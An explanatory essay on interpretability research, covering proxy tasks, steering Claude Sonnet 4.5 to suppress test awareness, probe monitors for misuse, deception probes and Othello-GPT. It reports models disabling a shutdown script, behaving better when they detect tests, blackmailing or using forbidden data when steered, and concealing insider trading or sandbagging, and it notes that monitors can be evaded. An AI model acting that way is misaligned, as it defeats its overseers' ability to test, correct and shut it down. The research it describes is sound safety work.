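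In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, one participant roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only be as good as GPT-3.5, where 0% is the performance of a crude model based on word frequencies. The missing 2% could therefore include everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, which is also where one would expect new dangers. Another participant replied that GPT-4 may owe most of its advantage to getting things right in a few crucial places, rather than to being slightly better everywhere.

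Nanda and his team now think a partial explanation is often enough. They suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think the field's successes have come from studying the legible structure.

They also changed course because there is now more to study. Until 2025, apart from a few minor cases, researchers could only theorise about models that behave differently because they detect a test. Now they can experiment on such models.

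The argument depends on researchers' goals. Nanda's team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well, and wants its research to produce useful results within about ten years. They describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't think it should stop.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

A North Star is an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from acting differently in tests. Researchers can't work on future models yet, so they also need a proxy task that they can try today and that gives objective feedback. For this North Star, a proxy task would be to take a current model that behaves better when it notices a test and try to suppress the effect.

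Nanda's team suggests checking a proxy task by asking whether success would make you believe you had got closer to the North Star. Lowering a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this check, because nobody knows what a given error means for anything researchers want to do. The team spent the first half of 2024 lowering this error, and Nanda says he learned little.

Even a good proxy can mislead people who optimise too hard for it. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically.

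A proxy task can also test an explanation. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider a step. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer the base model towards backtracking. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

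Venhoff and Arcuschin started from curiosity and found the proxy task afterwards. The team accepts this order but recommends a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which researchers who still have no way to test their idea should usually try something else.

### The simplest method first

The team calls its rule for choosing methods "method minimalism". Researchers should first try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They should develop something more complex only when these fail.

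In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned partway through a series of maths problems that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not examine the model's internals.

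Changing the prompt is a causal test here, much as intervening on activations would be, but it doesn't settle the question for every model. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from noticing tests

Nanda's main example is a study by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations that might lead it to act unethically. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much better at recognising tests, so the result might not show how it would behave outside them.

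The researchers looked at which learned features had become more active during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features included ones for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", and they responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. The team then steered the model to suppress its awareness of the test. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they did this both with sparse autoencoder features and with contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a real scenario and another introducing a fictional scenario. For the second method, they subtracted the difference between the two prompts' activations.

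With steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it sometimes behaved worse. Nanda and colleagues put the resulting misbehaviour rate at roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a scenario in which the model must train a content filter and can score better by using private data marked "do not use". Normally it refused. After the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and wrote that it was breaking the policy. In all of these experiments, it still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

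Nanda notes that Lindsey's team repaired a test that had stopped working, even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the model. He adds that after years of research on sparse autoencoders, the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he says that the field's work towards near-complete understanding was useless for this problem.

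The second conclusion is too strong if it covers the whole study. Sparse autoencoder features showed what had changed during training, which a vector for a concept chosen in advance could not have done. The Sonnet case fits well with Nanda's own view that autoencoders are good for coming up with unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept.

It is also uncertain how much the features related to noticing tests normally matter, because steering alone can't show this. To find out, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to 100 invented temptations from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Anthropic does not know how the effect works. Recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles, without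 any strategic deception. Or the steering vector itself might have contained something related to misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but say researchers need to check for it.

The effect did not carry over to the later Claude Opus 4.5. Hua reports that when Anthropic repeated the steering, the model mentioned tests less often but misbehaved about as much as before. Anthropic had stopped training on temptations that resembled its tests, and Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on noticing a test to do the right thing. Anthropic's assessment of the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 found that it mentions tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

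Lindsey's team also didn't follow the process that Nanda recommends. They started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have spoiled this study, since the researchers wanted to measure that rate. The work on the assistant axis began similarly, with a month or two spent exploring the vague question "What is the Assistant?". Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

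### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

Companies already use simple methods of this kind to catch misuse. A second language model can read every conversation to find harmful requests, but this is expensive. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that the model being monitored has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They are at Google DeepMind, and Nanda is a co-author. They compared the probes, which read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with language models that read the request itself. The overall error in this table gives much more weight to false alarms on ordinary requests than to missed attacks, because attacks are rare:

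| Monitor | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 33.87% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The selected probe was nearly as accurate overall as the two language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, which would trigger an alarm, but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average of every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so prompt length matters much less.

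Combining the two kinds of monitor worked best. The probe passed the 8% of requests it was uncertain about to a language model, and the combined error was lower than that of either monitor alone. But the error bars were wide, and none of the methods came close to stopping attackers who adapt to them. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the language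 model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier version in which a language model checked everything. That version refused slightly fewer queries, at 0.038%.

The new system was also the hardest to get around. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours. Part of the reason may be that the probe and the language model make different mistakes. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two language models, even though the researchers had trained all of them on similar data.

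These figures come from the companies that built the systems, but they are good evidence that probes are useful for monitoring. Neither company had to work out how its model represents a dangerous request, though both had to go beyond the simplest probe. Anthropic's version reads every layer and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, and it performed worse without these additions. The researchers added complexity where the simple version had failed, as method minimalism recommends.

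### The reply from ambitious researchers

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, published a personal response within days, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks but concedes that it may be impossible.

Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives you a little information, and the resulting picture can be wrong. With a proper debugger, you may see that several assumptions you hadn't noticed making were false. He expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

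He also thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Proxy tasks on today's models favor methods that work today, but what works can change quickly, as it did when steering didn't have the same effect on Opus 4.5. A commenter on Gao's essay adds that using a signal to improve a model gives the model an incentive to hide what the signal detects. Ambitious methods might hold up better, because they could help developers find and correct the cause of a problem.

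Nanda's team worries that research without proxy tasks lacks feedback. Gao replies that ambitious researchers have good ways to measure progress. They can test a circuit's faithfulness, or replace a feature's activations with the values that a human explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the indirect-object circuit found in GPT-2 small in 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, his team trained its models to be easy to interpret, while GPT-2 small is an ordinary model.

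Other critics think the most valuable discoveries are hard to plan for. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before coming up with their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that ambitious research could one day provide guarantees about a model's honesty, whereas pragmatic research may only make existing safety strategies a bit more effective.

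Nanda and colleagues say the argument about unplanned discoveries might be right, and they disagree among themselves about how much weight to give it. They want some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but they think too many already do, because people who go into interpretability tend to enjoy that kind of work. They therefore think an additional researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem.

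Ngo's examples are of people whose curiosity led to success, so we can't use them to estimate how many others spent their careers on ideas that led nowhere. On the other hand, a few years without practical results is weak evidence against research that people expect to be useful only much later. The case for pragmatism is therefore strongest for those who expect AGI soon. If AGI is decades away, working on basic understanding would make more sense, although Nanda's team would still want frequent checks against reality.

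### How this differs from the top-down position

Pragmatic researchers often end up with the same tools as top-down researchers, but for a different reason. Zou and colleagues argue that high-level representations are the right starting point for understanding networks. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the failures of mechanistic interpretability to "a flawed foundational assumption", so they wouldn't expect more effort to help much. By contrast, Nanda's team can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering will succeed with more time, and would welcome a complicated circuit-based method that did better on an important task.

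Different evidence would therefore count against each position. If no direction or other high-level representation in a model corresponded to honesty, a top-down programme would have a serious problem, while a pragmatic researcher would try another way to catch lies. But if a proxy task had little to do with the real problem, the pragmatic researcher could choose the wrong method without knowing it.

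The pragmatic position also covers work that is neither mechanistic nor top-down. Nanda's team distinguishes between using a model's internals and trying to understand the model, and considers each worth doing on its own. For example, Lindsey's team used internals to control Sonnet 4.5 without understanding much about it. The shutdown study explained Gemini's behaviour without looking at its activations.

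## Does finding a concept in the activations show that the model uses it?

Google and Anthropic use probes to catch misuse without knowing how their models represent a dangerous request. Zou and colleagues want to use similar tools to read whether a model is honest, which is harder to check. As Olah's dog-head example shows, researchers who search for a concept can easily mistake something that correlates with it for the concept itself.

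Someone who reports an "honesty direction" in a model could be making up to three claims:

1. The information is present: an observer can tell from the activations whether the model is being honest.
2. The model uses the information: its answers depend on what this direction carries.
3. The label is right: the direction represents honesty, and not something that usually accompanies it, such as an instruction to play an honest person.

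Evidence that a model's activations encode a concept may not be evidence that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy at detecting a property didn't reliably indicate how much that property affected the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can read the category of an object a person is viewing from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

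### Control tasks for probes

A probe with enough parameters can learn things the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word to one of 45 part-of-speech categories. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be in category 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the label.

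Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe identified parts of speech slightly better than the linear one, but it also memorised random labels with 92.8% accuracy. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so it could have memorised the real labels too. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

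Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe for parts of speech is 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% accurate on its second, but its selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it can recognise words more easily there.

Other researchers accept the need for controls but dispute this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the control task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one kind of probe worst, although the paper's other evidence suggested it was the best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)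 proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot then scores worse, without a separate control task.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main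 analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A selective probe is good evidence that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene.

### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions can produce false positives too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has only three hidden units and simply repeats its input. Given a number x, it sets the units to (x, 0, x) and calculates

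output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 3. If the patched part carries the number, the output should change from 1 to 3:

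| Patched part | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction in the last row is an equal mixture of the first two units. The reading along this direction is 0.71 in the run on 1 and 2.12 in the run on 3. To make up the difference of 1.41, the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (1, 1, 0). This sets the dormant unit, which is otherwise constant, to 1, and that change raises the output by 2. The experiment seems to show that the direction carries the number, but the two readings differ because of the other unit in the mixture, which has no effect on the output.

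Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which of the two name positions to avoid. The researchers looked for a direction that carries this signal, using a method that searches for whichever direction changes the output most when patched. They searched in two places between the two groups of heads: the residual stream, and an MLP layer that plays almost no part in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name:

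| Patched part | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The MLP direction appears to matter a great deal, but it fails two checks that the residual-stream direction passes. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model get the right answer, and most of the direction's effect disappears when the researchers remove the part that cannot affect the layer's output. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

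The researchers expect similar illusions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a model. They also think the illusion explains why others could change a model's answers about a fact by editing weights that didn't seem to store it. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant direction.

Top-down researchers are less likely to run into this problem than the GPT-2 result might suggest. They mostly work in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Many also find directions by subtracting one set's average activations from another's. The two sets barely differ along a dormant direction, so the result should contain little of it. But when steering, researchers often multiply a vector until the behaviour changes, which can also push activations to values they never have on real inputs.

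Even a real effect can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. The sudden loss also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds into, so the first experiment alone would make the region seem more essential to singing than it is.

### Othello-GPT

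Researchers have tested all three claims most thoroughly on a model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model was trained to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular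 one of the four possible opening moves. That model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, hardly better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The untrained network was a control, since a probe that worked out the board by itself should have succeeded on both networks. The trained network's activations therefore contained information about the board, apparently in a nonlinear form.

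To test whether the model used it, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a disc of the other colour. They repeated the edit over several layers because the next layer could otherwise restore the original disc. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out as errors. Judged against the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

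Some of the edited boards could never arise in a legal game, and on these the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have memorised the right moves for these positions, so this is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a model trained on Othello games linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" or "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for colour never got above 75%.

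The two codings contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, since "mine" means black when Black is about to move and white when White is. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't reverse the meaning of one signal depending on another, and it fails to recover the colours. A nonlinear probe can do this conversion itself, which made the model's representation look more complicated than it was. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against assuming that a model uses the categories that seem natural to people.

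With the new coding, they could edit the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations. This left 0.10 errors on average, as good as the earlier method. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02.

The better label also made it easier to trace how the model computes the board. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Heads in the first layer pass information about which squares are occupied to the rest of the model, and a linear probe applied after these heads distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used learned features to trace part of the next step, in which attention heads combine information from several earlier moves to compute who owns a group of discs.

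### What later work on Othello-GPT questioned

Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. This shouldn't happen if the model always works out the board before the moves. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suspect that the model has several circuits for choosing moves, and that simpler ones are often enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

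OthelloGPT seems to work out the state of the board using many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that other researchers had found. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't apply this rule anywhere else on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. A programmer would write one general rule for flipping discs, but no one has found such a rule in the model.

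Singh and colleagues looked for more of these neurons by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the model's eight layers. They then removed the neurons that supposedly detect one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The trees therefore identify neurons that matter for particular patterns, but the model usually still gave the move some probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

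It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a less encouraging result by Vafa and colleagues for an Othello model trained on championship games. This model predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

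*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took Othello models that almost always made legal moves and trained them on small new tasks to test whether they relied on the board when generalising. The models did not treat two games as equivalent even when both led to the same board. A model can therefore use the board to choose legal moves without using it for every task.

These findings limit what one can conclude about Othello-GPT, but the original conclusion has held up well. The board is present in the model's activations, and the model uses it to choose moves. A better-chosen probe was enough to correct the mistake about colours, without a complete circuit. This favours the top-down approach more than Olah's warning suggests, but Othello is an unusually easy case because anyone who knows the rules can work out the true board.

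### Truth and deception probes on new data

There are no known correct labels for what a language model believes, so researchers usually train truth probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. They hope the probe detects what the model believes instead of some other difference between the two sets of statements.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods, one of which trains a probe on labelled statements. These probes did not reliably work on simple negations of the kind of statements they were trained on. For example, a probe that has only learned to recognise familiar combinations of words might classify both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

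The other method uses unlabeled data to look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if the direction represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann object that other properties meet this condition too. If most people believe a statement, for instance, they usually disbelieve its negation, so the method could find what people commonly believe instead of what the model believes.

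Later probes did much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One training set used contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, following Zou and colleagues, and the other used simple role-playing scenarios. On more realistic tests, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, the probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

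This is good evidence that a probe trained on artificial examples can detect some realistic deception. But a false alarm rate of 1% is high if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

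A probe may also do well on one set of tests and fail on another. The simplest cyberattack probe that Kramár and colleagues tested failed on very long prompts because of how it averaged its scores, a problem unrelated to whether it had found the right concept. A deception probe could fail in the same way, or because it had learned the wrong concept, and its accuracy on familiar examples would not reveal either problem.

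### The top-down reply

Top-down researchers can reply that they don't rely on probes alone. Three of Zou and colleagues' four grades of evidence come from interventions. When reading and control agree, as they did for the emotion vectors in Claude, the link between the activations and the concept is less likely to be a coincidence.

They can also reply that many purposes don't require all three claims. A company that wants to catch dangerous requests needs a probe that stays accurate on the requests it actually receives, whether or not the model uses the same information. A company that wants a more cheerful chatbot needs a vector that makes it more cheerful with few side effects, even if the model normally becomes cheerful in some other way.

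This is a good reply when mistakes become visible and developers can test the tool on cases like those it will be used on. It is weaker when someone wants to conclude from a low deception score that a model is honest. The model might represent a new kind of deception differently, or the probe might have learned to detect an instruction to pretend, which would be absent when a model deceives on its own initiative.

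Even when reading and editing a direction give consistent results, researchers can be wrong about what it means. Li and colleagues could both read and edit the colours, but they had labelled as "black" or "white" what the model represented as "mine" or "yours". The mistake didn't affect their edits, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label to the other. Honesty and the things that accompany it in training data, however, can occur separately much more easily.

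### A test for an honesty direction

A decisive test would use cases in which honesty comes apart from truth. Suppose researchers have trained one model to believe that the capital of France is Paris and another to believe that it is Lyon. Each model then answers honestly in one case and lies in the other:

| Belief | Answer | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon | Lyon | Yes | No |
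| Paris | Lyon | No | No |
| Lyon | Paris | No | Yes |

A probe for honesty should give the first two answers high scores and the last two low ones. A probe for truth would group the first answer with the last. Researchers should also include cases where a model speaks for a character in a story, to check the probe doesn't just detect pretending.

Next, they would measure the direction's value in an honest run of each model and patch it into a run in which the same model is about to lie. If the models use the direction and its label is right, the model that believes the answer is Paris should switch from "Lyon" to "Paris". The model that believes the answer is Lyon should switch from "Paris" to "Lyon", a false answer that we would not expect if the direction represented truth.

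Hu and colleagues recommend stating such predictions in advance, including what an intervention should leave unchanged. Here, the patch shouldn't affect answers that were already honest or the models' accuracy on other subjects. Using values from real runs would keep the activations close to their normal range, and removing any part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers would help rule out the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found. The researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with kinds of lies that weren't used to find the direction.

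The hardest part would be making sure that the models really hold the beliefs in the table. A model trained to say "Lyon" might only have learned to repeat the word, so researchers would have to check that it also relies on the belief in other tasks where it has no reason to lie, such as planning a trip to the French capital.

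## Do circuit explanations account for what the network does?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" reproduced most of GPT-2 small's performance but failed their hardest test of completeness. Critics of mechanistic work think such gaps are unavoidable. They argue that networks are redundant, that tracing circuits in large models takes too much work, that several explanations can fit one network, and that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out rare cases.

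### Networks that keep working without a layer

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer's layers do, so information can pass through a block or go around it. A network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and removing one block leaves four. An older design such as VGG has only one path, so removing any layer breaks that path.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed layers from networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Removing any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, removing one block had no noticeable effect unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. Removing ten blocks left only about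 a thousandth of the paths through the network, but the error rate rose only to around 20%. The network also tolerated some reordering of its blocks.

Veit and his co-authors concluded that a residual network behaves like a collection of many shallow networks that don't depend strongly on each other. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) offers a different explanation: one block makes a rough estimate and the next few refine it, so removing a block makes the estimate slightly worse.

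Zou and colleagues consider the findings of these papers, and similar findings in language models, incompatible with a purely circuit-based explanation. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a weaker conclusion from layer removal, that we learn much less from individual components than from how they are organised. Circuit researchers could agree with that, since they study how components connect.

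### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones about which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the effect on later layers.

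A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the answer's score by itself. Removing the component should lower the score by that amount if no later component reacts. If an attention head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top answer lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. On average, the compensation was incomplete for every attention layer after the 13th.

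Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. Here too the repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They identified two causes:

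- Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, which amplifies everything else in it. This might account for roughly 30% of the repair.
- Some neurons partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to the answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head costs only 0.3, because the neuron has nothing left to cancel.

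Neither cause requires the network to have a backup component. Both also explain self-repair in terms of components and their connections, so self-repair is compatible with circuit explanations. But because of self-repair, researchers can't measure a component's importance just by removing it and seeing how much worse the model gets.

Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem than it sounds. To find a circuit, researchers only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one component has an effect of 1 and another has an effect of 0.01, a 70% repair reduces the first effect to 0.3, which is still 30 times as large as the second.

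The reply fails when other parts of the network compensate almost completely for what was removed. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers had little effect, so a search based on removal alone could have missed the heads that normally copy the answer. Wang and colleagues found them because they used path patching, which measures each head's direct effect on the output.

Circuit explanations would face a more serious problem if many parts of a network could do the same job and whichever came first did it. There is some evidence of this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began copying names too. Previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way, though the evidence is anecdotal. Some jobs seem to be done by particular heads and others by whichever head comes first, so a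 circuit diagram has to show when each part acts.

### Layers that undo each other's work

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar to compensation even in models that nobody had interfered with. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families they studied, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. If one layer adds (1, 0) and the next adds (−0.2, 0.98), the second removes a fifth of what the first added.

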